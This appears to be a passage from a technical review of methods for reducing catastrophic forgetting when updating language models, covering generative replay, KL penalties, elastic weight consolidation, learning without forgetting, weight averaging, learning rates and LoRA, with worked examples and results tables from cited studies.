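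The replay loss can take two forms. Ordinary next-word training treats each generated word as the right answer. The alternative is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the updated model's. On text that the frozen copy generated, the two are equivalent on average, because

KL = E[log P_old(x)] − E[log P_new(x)]

where E is the average over texts x sampled from the frozen copy. The first term does not depend on the new weights. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss on the generated text, so lowering one lowers the other.

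Training on a sampled word gives a noisier gradient than matching the frozen copy's full probabilities. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Leipzig" a probability of 0.8 as a composer's birthplace and "Vienna" 0.2, and the model being updated still does the same. The gradient of the KL divergence is then zero. Ordinary training uses a single sampled word. If that word is "Leipzig", the step raises the score of "Leipzig" by 0.2 times the step size. If it is "Vienna", the step lowers the score of "Leipzig" by 0.8 times the step size. These changes cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, but in a small batch they rarely cancel exactly.

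### Arithmetic, mathematics and Verilog

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. When they also trained it on examples of the earlier tasks, sampled from a frozen copy of the model before each new task, it forgot nothing. This is an easy case, because any correct sum helps preserve the rule for addition. They also began each generated sequence with a marker for the data set it should resemble, which avoids the problem Sun and colleagues described, in which older tasks make up a shrinking share of the generated examples.

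Next they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it further on 10 million tokens of mathematics, with λ = 10. Ordinary training taught the model mathematics well but raised its loss on the web text. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked about equally well with real pretraining text and generated text. Next-word training on replay text was only slightly worse. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small added set of weights, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary training.

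Real old text may still be worth having because replaying it can also help a model learn the new material, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. In models with 150 million weights, replay increased the data efficiency of fine-tuning by a factor of up to 1.87.

The third experiment, which is closest to a maintainer's situation, used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pretraining data Meta has not published. Chat models usually learn to write only the replies in a conversation, so they may be unable to invent realistic user questions. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, and it generated the kind of documents found in pretraining data. The first three samples were the opening of a paper on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

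They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To measure forgetting, they averaged its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also replayed the public training data of OLMo 3, a different model. With the KL penalty, both the generated text and the OLMo data prevented almost all forgetting. However, next-word training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

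This is probably because the OLMo data was new to Llama. Next-word training on it updates the model a second time, teaching it to predict another developer's choice of documents. The KL penalty uses the same documents only to compare the updated model's predictions with the frozen copy's, so who wrote them matters little. A maintainer who borrows another model's data should therefore train the model to match the frozen copy's predictions instead of training it to predict the next word.

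The multiple-choice tests behind the Verilog result do not show whether the model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests, which a maintainer of a chat model would want to know. Judging by the three samples, the generated documents contained few signs of either behaviour. The maintainer could add real user questions to the replay set and penalise changes in the model's predicted replies.

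### Protection for outdated facts

Training on text from a frozen copy of the model protects the copy's outdated facts as much as its correct ones. The experiments with arithmetic, mathematics and Verilog did not test this, because they taught new skills rather than correcting old facts.

Suppose the frozen copy gives "Rossi" a probability of 0.9 as the football club's coach and "Silva" 0.1. If the same sentence about the coach appears equally often in the new text, where it always ends in "Silva", and in the replay text, the total loss is lowest when the updated model gives "Silva" a probability of

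(1 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1 this is 55%. At λ = 10, the strength used in the mathematics experiment, it is only 18%, and the model would still name Rossi. In practice the conflict is usually weaker, because generated text will seldom mention this club. For facts that come up often, such as who leads a large country, a maintainer should search the generated text and discard outdated passages.

### Models with no room left

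Replay cannot help a model that has no space for the new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store two to four bits of information per weight, and *How much can language models memorize?* puts the figure at about 3.6. At that rate, a model with six million weights can hold about 2.7 megabytes.

They pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000 per weight, or about 100 billion tokens. They then trained both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text each model had generated itself. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ only traded performance in one language for performance in the other.

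Long pretraining could cause extra forgetting in other ways. For example, Rofin and colleagues found that it can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. But Marek and colleagues also trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish in various proportions until the models stopped improving. None reached a low loss on both languages. The models learned both languages at the same time, so forgetting cannot explain this result, and limited capacity is the natural explanation.

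Further tests fitted this account. With a weak penalty, every model tested reached a set loss on Spanish, but with severe forgetting. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models failed to reach that loss within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less. Replay still mattered more than size. In a similar test with mathematics, a KL penalty on pretraining text removed most of the forgetting across a range of model sizes.

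The limit matters because developers who want models that are cheap to run now train small ones for a very long time. Getting the best result from a given amount of compute takes about 7 to 20 training tokens per weight, but some small models have had up to 60,000. That ratio is only a rough guide to how full a model is, since Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information directly, and most of their models had at most 46 million weights. If forgetting persists however strongly a maintainer penalises it, the remaining options are to accept some loss, move to a larger model or supply the new facts through retrieval.

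### Faster training

A low learning rate reduces forgetting but makes an update slower. Marek and colleagues measured this by training models with six million weights on Spanish until each reached the same loss. Once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps with no further benefit.

Replay changes the choice of learning rate because the loss then penalises damage to old predictions at every step. With old and new text mixed in each batch, the models could train at a high learning rate, reach the target much sooner and still forget little. The time saved can help offset the time spent generating and processing the replay text. These were single updates to very small models, so the finding is a reason to test higher rates on large models, not a recommended setting.

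### Repeated training on generated text

A common objection is that training on a model's own output leads to collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a fair die. In ten rolls, there is a 16% chance that a given number, such as 2, never comes up. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again, and neither can any die copied from it.

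Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, tested whether generative replay has this problem. They first trained image generators on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then at each later stage trained only on images generated at the stage before. The generated images drifted until, by a standard measure of image similarity, they were as far from the original photographs as an unrelated collection of pictures. The labels drifted faster, and within a few stages a classifier trained on the generated images could identify real flowers little better than by guessing.

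Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but this is too strong for their evidence, which comes from small images and simple artificial data and includes no language models. The speed of the decline also depends on how well the generator works. The 2017 chain of digit classifiers lost only 0.25 points over five stages. In another test, Zverev and colleagues could tell real images from replayed ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. This shows that the two differ, but replay can work with imperfect copies, as it did with the OLMo data for Llama.

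A single update with one frozen copy is different because the copy learned from real data and the updated model starts from the same weights. With the KL penalty, the updated model also learns from the copy's full predictions. In the die example, this is like being told with every roll that a 2 has a probability of one in six, so the 2 isn't forgotten even if it never comes up.

Rare subjects can still be missing from the generated text, because its topics are sampled at random. If the copy mentions a certain composer once in ten million tokens, a replay set of one million tokens has about a 10% chance of including the name. If the name is missing, nothing would protect the model's knowledge of the composer from being lost as a side effect of the update. A maintainer who uses generated replay should therefore also test the recall of rare names.

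The danger grows when each update takes its samples from the model produced by the last one, because errors in one version then enter the training data of the next. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that keeping a fixed share of real data in every generation limits how far a model can drift from the true distribution. Xie and Hu add that the share of generated data must stay below a limit that varies with the task.

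These results are less reassuring for a series of updates, because they concern real data of the kind the model is meant to preserve, while the real data in an update is new. If this month's football news never mentions the composer, the only training text about the composer is generated, however much real news the update contains. A broad web crawl is safer because it repeats much old material.

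*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses this feedback mathematically. In its setting, a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences, while an opponent may mix the generator's own past outputs into the examples. The feedback does no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration, but it can make success impossible to guarantee if the number depends on the language. The methods that succeed resemble practical precautions such as watermarking and filtering generated text. A maintainer who generates replay text has an advantage over someone who collects web pages, because the maintainer knows exactly which text is generated. However, the theory covers only whether sentences are valid, not whether the model retains facts it learned earlier.

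The most direct evidence on long sequences in language models comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They gave a model 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. Before each new set, a frozen copy of the previous version generated 300 sequences, and the model learned to match the copy's predictions on them. They combined this replay with three other methods: a penalty on changed outputs, a penalty on changed weights, and LoRA with the added weights merged into the model after each set. The table gives the half-life of the learned answers, counted in further sets:

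| Method | Random symbol pairs | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best single method | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| All four together | 19 | 32 | 32 |

After all 100 sets, the model correctly answered 1.2% of the questions without protection, 8.1% with the best single method and 34.9% with all four methods together, averaged over the three kinds of question. Replay worked far better alongside merged LoRA. On the real questions, using both raised accuracy by 46.9 points, while the gains from using each alone add up to 13.9 points.

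Several factors likely explain why replay prevented all forgetting on the four arithmetic tasks but not here. Before the last update, the model had seen between 4,950 and 9,900 questions, so 300 generated sequences could cover at most 3% to 6% of them. All the sequences were also generated from one shared token, so the share from the oldest sets can shrink. Finally, each isolated fact needs its own example, while a few sums can represent all of addition. Generated replay is therefore better suited to preserving skills and common knowledge than to preserving long lists of separate facts.

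With every method that Zhang and colleagues tried, the model also lost much of its general ability in mathematics and knowledge tests. The replayed sequences represented the earlier question sets and not the original pretraining data, so they probably did little to protect that ability. A maintainer who updates a model every month could keep the original version and generate part of the replay text from it each time. That text would not contain errors from later updates, but the maintainer would still need samples from newer versions to preserve what the model has learned since.

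## Penalising change and averaging weights

Replay text takes time to generate and to train on. A faster group of methods uses only the new data during the update and keeps the model close to a reference, called the anchor. The anchor is the old weights in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and the old model's outputs in learning without forgetting (LwF). Weight averaging lets the weights change and then moves them part of the way back.

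### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule. If a model with weights θ learns from old data A and then from new data B, the rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information about the weights from the old data is therefore in the middle term. A developer who knew that term exactly could train on the new data alone and get the same weights as from training on both.

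Nobody can compute that term for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on the old weights θ*. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the training loss becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value. Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring on weight i, and λ sets how much the old data counts overall.

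The stiffness for each weight comes from the Fisher information. The developer runs the old model on a sample of old examples, measures how strongly the log-probability of each answer responds to changes in each weight, then squares these responses and averages them over the sample. Near a minimum of the old loss, this average equals the curvature of that loss along the weight, so the penalty estimates how much the model will forget. The developer needs the old data, or something similar to it, only once, before the update begins.

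In the two-weight model, the old prediction depends only on the first weight, so the importances are 1 and 0. EWC then minimises

½(0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

For any λ, both terms are zero at (1, −4/3), the weights that fit both items. With a penalty that treats the two weights equally, training ends at (0.68, −0.24) when λ is 1. The prediction for the old item drops from 1 to 0.68, and the prediction for the new item is 0.4 instead of 0.

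Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in networks that classified handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first order. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second order properly. With EWC, the network learned three orders in sequence and stayed accurate on all of them. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

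A harder test used sets of ten Atari games, with one point for each game played at human level. Agents without EWC never scored more than one point in total. Agents with EWC learned several games, though they did not match ten networks trained separately.

### What the importance estimate misses

The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight, and so leaves out interactions between weights.

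Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the old input is (1, 1) with a target of 1, and the new input is (1, 0) with a target of 0. The weights (0, 1) fit both items, because lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount leaves the old prediction unchanged. A penalty based on the full matrix would be zero for this change. EWC uses only the diagonal, which gives both weights an importance of 1, so it penalises both changes. With λ = 1, it stops at (0.25, 0.5), where the new prediction is still 0.25 and the old one has fallen to 0.75.

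The diagonal approximation can also make the penalty too small. If both weights rise by 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.02, but the penalty is 0.01. With a thousand such weights moving together, the penalty would be a thousand times too small.

Another weakness is that the Fisher information describes the loss only close to the old weights. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99. A weight that directly sets that answer's score has an importance of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If an update lowers the score by 5, the penalty predicts a rise in loss of 0.12, but the probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises by 0.91. The penalty may therefore give the least protection to the facts the model is surest of.

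Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of such overconfidence in their own method. When they added noise to a game-playing network's weights only in directions they estimated would not affect its output, the score fell as much as it did with noise that merely favoured the less important weights. They considered this overconfidence the chief limitation of their method.

The springs add up over a series of updates. If a weight had value 1 and importance 3 after one update, then value 2 and importance 1 after the next, the two penalties are equivalent to one spring of stiffness 4 attached at 1.25. The stiffness never decreases. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* (2025) objects that EWC and similar methods guard against forgetting but cannot shed outdated information. The springs hold Rossi's name in place along with the composer's birthplace. A developer could shrink all the old importances a little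 before each update, but that would loosen the hold on both.

### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an image classifier new categories without the photographs it was first trained on. They added an output layer for the new categories. Before training, they ran the old network on the new photographs and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories. They then trained the network to produce the correct labels through the new layer and the recorded probabilities through the old one.

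They softened the recorded probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so that the less likely categories count for more. The table shows accuracy on the old task, in per cent:

| Old task, then new task | Before the update | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | Training on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then indoor scenes | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
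| Places, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Objects, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

LwF prevented 63% of the loss when the new photographs showed indoor scenes, 55% when they showed birds, and only 28% when they showed digits. A network's response to a handwritten 7 has little to do with how it tells a spaniel from a terrier, so preserving that response does little to preserve that ability. When the old and new images were more alike, LwF gave a better trade-off than an equal penalty on the weights. Li and Hoiem argue that this is because many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output.

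The method is less suited to language models. Li and Hoiem's network had separate output layers, so the recorded probabilities did not contradict the new labels. A language model has one output, the next word. In a sentence about the football club, the recorded prediction is "Rossi" and the new text has "Silva", so the penalty resists the change the model should make. It also does not protect what the model knows about the composer, whom the new text never mentions.

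The two-weight model shows the same problem. Matching the old output of 0.8 on the new item, with λ = 1, gives weights of (0.68, −0.24), the same as the equal penalty and half of the ordinary step. This may be why LwF made no difference in *TiC-LM*. A KL penalty on text that the old model generated works better because that text covers what the old model learned.

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried both penalties on Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion weights that gives written answers to questions about images. The model learned the 200 categories of ImageNet-R, an image collection, in ten groups of 20, from five labelled images per category, and was then tested on all 200. Plain fine-tuning reached 64.5%, EWC 62.5%, an equal penalty on the weights 61.0% and LwF 69.8%. When they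 split the categories into 20 groups, LwF was no better than plain fine-tuning.

LwF did much better at finding objects in COCO, another photograph collection. With a larger model and five groups of categories, it raised the final detection score from 7.1 to 13.9, while EWC left it at 7.1. Lou and colleagues think that matching the old outputs preserved the ability to locate objects. COCO photographs also tend to show several kinds of object, so the new photographs probably tested much of the old knowledge too.

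### Averaging old and new weights

The simplest way to limit change is to pause training now and then and replace the weights θ with

θ ← βa + (1 − β)θ

where a is an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and β is the share it gets. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, which they later revised, tested how much this achieves on its own. It needs no old data and no extra term in the loss, but the developer has to keep a second copy of the trained weights. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, that copy took 6.9 gigabytes, while 500 stored replay examples took about 0.3 megabytes.

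With plain gradient descent, averaging after every step is equivalent to penalising changes to all the weights equally, apart from a change in the learning rate. In the two-weight model, the midpoint between the old weights (1, 0) and the updated ones (0.36, −0.48) is again (0.68, −0.24). Averaging is thus like EWC without the importance estimates. Omitting these estimates is not always a disadvantage, since Kleiman and colleagues got a better trade-off from the equal penalty than from EWC in a small test where a network learned the even digits and then the odd ones.

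The checkpoint can stay fixed throughout an update, as in the method Kleiman and colleagues introduce, or it can move. In Lookahead, a training method from 2019, each average becomes the next checkpoint. In the two-weight model, another training step from (0.68, −0.24) leads back to (0.36, −0.48). Averaging with the fixed checkpoint then restores the old prediction to 0.68 every time. With the moving checkpoint, the old prediction after each average is 0.68, 0.52, 0.44 and so on, approaching 0.36.

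This makes the fixed checkpoint seem safer, but the result also depends on the share each checkpoint gets in the average. Kleiman and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Qwen3-14B to classify encyclopedia entries, product reviews, questions and news stories, one task after another. In their main comparison, they averaged four times per task, giving the fixed checkpoint a 16% share each time and the moving one 50%. Average accuracy at the end was 79.9% with the fixed checkpoint, 79.6% with the moving one and 78.6% with replay. When they tuned the shares, the moving checkpoint reached 80.7% and the fixed one stayed at 79.9%.

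Replay was a weak competitor here because it had only 20 stored examples from each earlier task, but it still beat both kinds of averaging, at their standard settings, in a model with 1.7 billion weights. The models also needed only modest protection from forgetting. When the 14-billion-weight model learned the tasks in a different order, it reached 79.0% with no protection, 79.9% with the fixed checkpoint and 79.3% with the moving one.

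In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned school mathematics and then three legal classification tasks. These are average accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

| Training on law | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.1 | 91.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| Four averages, fixed checkpoint | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| Four averages, moving checkpoint | 71.8 | 89.8 |
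| One average at the end | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| 1% replay, half the learning rate | 74.5 | 89.7 |
| 10% replay, half the learning rate | 75.8 | 88.8 |

Continuing to train after averaging raises the law score by about two points compared with averaging once at the end. But halving the learning rate achieves most of what averaging does. Over five runs, the fixed checkpoint's advantage in mathematics over the lower learning rate was 0.65 points, with a standard deviation of 1.19. A maintainer who has even a few old examples can protect mathematics better with replay, though the law score will be slightly lower.

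The timing of the averaging mattered far more in Llama 2 7B, an older model. Its mathematics score was 42% before the legal training and zero after plain fine-tuning. Averaging once at the end left the score at 0.15%, while averaging four times along the way left it at 46%. However, the model averaged four times learned nothing new on at least one part of the law test, which covered terms of service. It scored 13% there, the same as the original Llama, while plain fine-tuning reached 86%.

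A fixed checkpoint also lets the maintainer choose which knowledge to favour. Kleiman and colleagues compared keeping the checkpoint saved after the product reviews as the reference for all later tasks with renewing the reference after each task. With the fixed reference, final accuracy was 3.3 points higher on reviews and 1.8 points lower on questions. The gain on reviews varied widely between runs (standard deviation 3.1 points).

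### Which version to use as the anchor

After several updates, a maintainer has a series of versions to choose from. An exponentially averaged anchor combines them all:

aₜ = (1 − γ)aₜ₋₁ + γθₜ

where θₜ is the version after update t and γ is the share that the newest version gets. A version from k updates earlier has a share of γ(1 − γ)ᵏ, except that the very first keeps whatever is left over.

Lou and colleagues compared this anchor with three others in RaPO, their method for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the updates favour the answers that earn the most reward. RaPO adds a bonus of

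0.5 · exp(−20D)

to the reward for every answer, right or wrong. D is the average amount, per token, by which the new model's log-probability for the answer exceeds the anchor's, or zero if it does not. Of two correct answers, the one that departs less from the anchor earns more. At D = 0 the bonus is 0.5, and at D = 0.05 it is 0.18.

The table shows final accuracy on the ten groups from ImageNet-R, the average drop from each earlier group's best accuracy, and the final detection score on COCO:

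| Anchor | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R forgetting | COCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 85.92 | 4.69 | 19.31 |
| Exponential average | 84.86 | 5.65 | 18.61 |
| Model after the first group | 83.88 | 7.24 | 17.34 |
| Base model | 82.68 | 9.43 | 16.88 |
| No bonus | 79.43 | 13.17 | 16.27 |

Every anchor beat training without the bonus. The previous version came first on both collections, but its lead over the exponential average on ImageNet-R was only 1.06 points, and each score varied by about 2 points across three random orders of the categories. The evidence for preferring recent anchors to the base model is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring the previous version to the average.

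Lou and colleagues explain that the average responds too slowly when the task changes abruptly, as each group brings 20 categories that the model has not yet trained on. They give the decay factor γ as 0.1. If γ is the newest version's share of the average, then by the start of the tenth group the newest version makes up only 10% of the anchor, and the version after the first group still makes up 43%. Staying close to such an anchor does little to protect the categories learned most recently, which fits their explanation. If γ is instead the share that the old average keeps, the anchor is 90% newest version and should hardly lag.

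If drift is gradual and every update moves a weight by the same small distance d, the average trails the newest version by d(1 − γ)/γ, which is one update's worth at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.1. When each month's text closely resembles the last, an anchor a few months behind still holds nearly everything worth protecting, and averaging evens out the random errors of single updates. Lou and colleagues did not test whether this makes the average a better anchor than the previous version under gradual drift. They did train models on the same categories in changing visual styles, a milder kind of change. Plain fine-tuning forgot only 1.3 points there, compared with 39.8 on ImageNet-R, but they did not compare anchors in that setting.

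The test also puts early anchors at a disadvantage because it scores only categories that the model trained on during the sequence, and the base model had none of that training. In a news update, most of the knowledge worth protecting comes from the original pretraining, so an early version is more useful as an anchor. If each update loses a little knowledge, an anchor based on the previous version loses it too, but ten updates may be too few to reveal this weakness.

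### Translation skills that general tests miss

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of limiting forgetting, first in a model with one billion weights. Plain fine-tuning on translations into English lowered the model's average score on eight general tests by 6.3 to 8.1 points, depending on the source language. EWC kept the fall to 2.5 points or less. For nearly every setting of the other methods, some setting of EWC gave both better translations and better general scores.

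They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. This time they also tested whether the model still followed instructions on the formality, grammatical gender and length of its translations. For example, when asked for a formal Spanish translation, the original model used the polite "usted", but the fine-tuned model used the familiar form.

| Method | Translation quality | General tests | Translation instructions |
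|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, importance from general examples | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, importance from instruction examples | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| KL penalty on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixing in general and instruction examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
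| The same, with instructions worded differently from the test | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

EWC limited the drop in general test scores to 1.7 points, but the model followed translation instructions only slightly better than after plain fine-tuning. A maintainer who checked only the general score would have missed this problem and released the model.

Scholz and colleagues attribute the loss of control over formality to pressure from the new data, rather than to the general examples having assigned the strongest penalties to the wrong weights. Estimating importance from instruction examples did not help, and the two estimates were spread across the model's layers in nearly the same way. In their account, training on translation barely pushes on the weights behind arithmetic or programming, so a weak penalty is enough to hold them in place. But choosing between formal and informal wording is part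 of translating, so every batch pushes on the weights behind it and overcomes the penalty. They did not track individual weights, so this remains a hypothesis. It would also help explain why EWC achieved so little on ImageNet-R, where each new group called for the same skill as the last.

The KL penalty failed because it compared the old and new models only on the translation data. LwF often fails for the same reason. Selective projection decay did best among the methods that used no instruction examples, though the experiment does not show why. This method pulls a block of weights back towards its original values only when an update seems to be heading towards higher loss.

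Mixing in 1,600 instruction examples nearly restored the original score, but only when their wording matched the test. The examples also protected only the kind of instruction they contained. Adding examples about grammatical gender raised accuracy on gender to 77.9%, compared with 17.8% after plain fine-tuning, but accuracy on formality fell slightly below its level after plain fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues leave open whether examples with many different wordings would preserve the skill itself. Until someone tests that, a maintainer who mixes in such examples should check the result with instructions worded differently from those in the training data.

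## Low learning rates, low-rank updates and reinforcement learning

A maintainer can also limit forgetting by changing the size of the training steps, the set of weights they update, or the source of the answers the model trains on. Each of these changes has a drawback, and not all of them can teach a model new facts.

| Choice | Main cost | New facts | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | More training steps | Yes, given enough steps | Yes |
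| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Often more training data for the same result | Yes, but with no reliable protection | Yes, sometimes only at a high rank |
| Reinforcement learning | Several generated answers per question | Rarely | Yes, if a program can check the answers |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A model with special memory layers | Yes | Not yet tested |

### The learning rate

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with one billion weights, at a range of learning rates. Among versions with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their hidden states had also turned further from the original directions.

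To find out why, they examined individual training steps. Doubling a step's length roughly doubled how far the hidden states turned but less than doubled the fall in the loss. Suppose a full step turns the hidden states by 1 degree and lowers the loss by 0.020, while a half step turns them by 0.5 degrees and lowers the loss by 0.015. Lowering the loss by 0.060 then takes three full steps and 3 degrees of turning, or four half steps and only 2 degrees.

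The benefit runs out at some point, as Marek and colleagues found with their small models.

The best rate may also change during an update. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting from each step. The limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. To keep it constant, a developer would start with a low rate and double it once the loss had fallen to a quarter of its initial value. Most schedules instead lower the rate towards the end. Actual forgetting can be lower than the limit, so it is still worth comparing such a schedule with a constant low rate.

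### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices, which are the only ones it trains:

W′ = W + γBA

If W turns d₁ input numbers into d₂ output numbers, A has r rows and d₁ columns, and B has d₂ rows and r columns. A condenses the input into r numbers, and B turns these into a change in the output. The number r is the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

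LoRA adds and trains r·d₁ + r·d₂ weights for each layer it adapts. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights of its own. For that layer, LoRA trains 131,072 weights at rank 16, or 0.8% as many, and 2,097,152 at rank 256, or 12.5% as many. This saves a lot of memory during training. A maintainer who stores BA separately can also remove it to recover the old model exactly, but this removes the new knowledge too.

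A low-rank change can still be large or harmful. A gradient step on a single token changes a layer's weights by a rank-one matrix, and the step that made the two-weight model forget was also rank-one.

### The evidence for LoRA in 2024

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares percentage scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256. The first pair of columns gives the best score on the new subject, and the second gives the average score on the three tests at or near the end of training.

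| New data | New subject, full | New subject, LoRA | Old tests, full | Old tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics problems with answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA protected old abilities well during training on code but made almost no difference with mathematics. It also learned more slowly, needing 20 billion tokens of code to match what full fine-tuning had learned from 4 billion. LoRA tended to offer the better balance of learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

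Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a simpler pattern. Kalajdzievski trained a chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, on either instructions or news articles from September 2023, which were newer than the model. The measure of forgetting was the updated model's loss on Wikipedia text, with the original model's predictions serving as the right answers. For the news articles, the results fell close to a straight line:

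forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × (loss on the new data)

Every fall of 0.1 in the loss on the news therefore raised forgetting by about 0.11, whatever the rank. The line accounted for 97% of the variation in forgetting with news, and a steeper one accounted for 95% with instructions. Kalajdzievski also fitted a law that predicts forgetting from the number of trained weights P and the number of steps N:

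forgetting = s − c · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are positive constants that depend on the data. As P or N grows, the term in square brackets shrinks, so forgetting rises towards a ceiling. Training fewer weights reduces forgetting, but mainly because the model learns less.

Training also weakened the model's safety behaviour. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. At rank 8, the lowest tested, it refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on instructions. A maintainer who updates a chat model with harmless news should therefore retest its refusals.

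Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer weights cannot prevent forgetting if the model must reach a given loss on the new data. But these experiments varied the rank and the length of training, not the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues later found that the learning rate changes how much a model forgets at equal loss.

### Comparing LoRA at many learning rates

The learning rate also explains much of the advantage LoRA appeared to have in Biderman and colleagues' 2024 study, which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the rate where each learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the methods across many rates. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics. When they considered only the rate at which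 each method learned best, they reproduced the 2024 result. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

Their result depends on using the same optimiser as in pretraining. They pretrained GPT-2 with two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon, and each version balanced learning and forgetting best when they fine-tuned it with the optimiser they had used to pretrain it. Someone who updates an open model should therefore find out which optimiser its developer used.

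LoRA seems to offer little protection against forgetting when it teaches a model as many new facts as full fine-tuning does. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from four tests. Its figures add up to 551 answers learned and 705 known answers lost with LoRA, compared with 549 learned and 703 lost with full fine-tuning. The twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues also used low-rank updates, and the model's general score still fell by almost 19 points.

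LoRA can learn less and forget more than full fine-tuning, as it did in the mathematics experiment of Marek and colleagues. However, they used the same low learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new data equally well, but forgot more when the learning rate was large.

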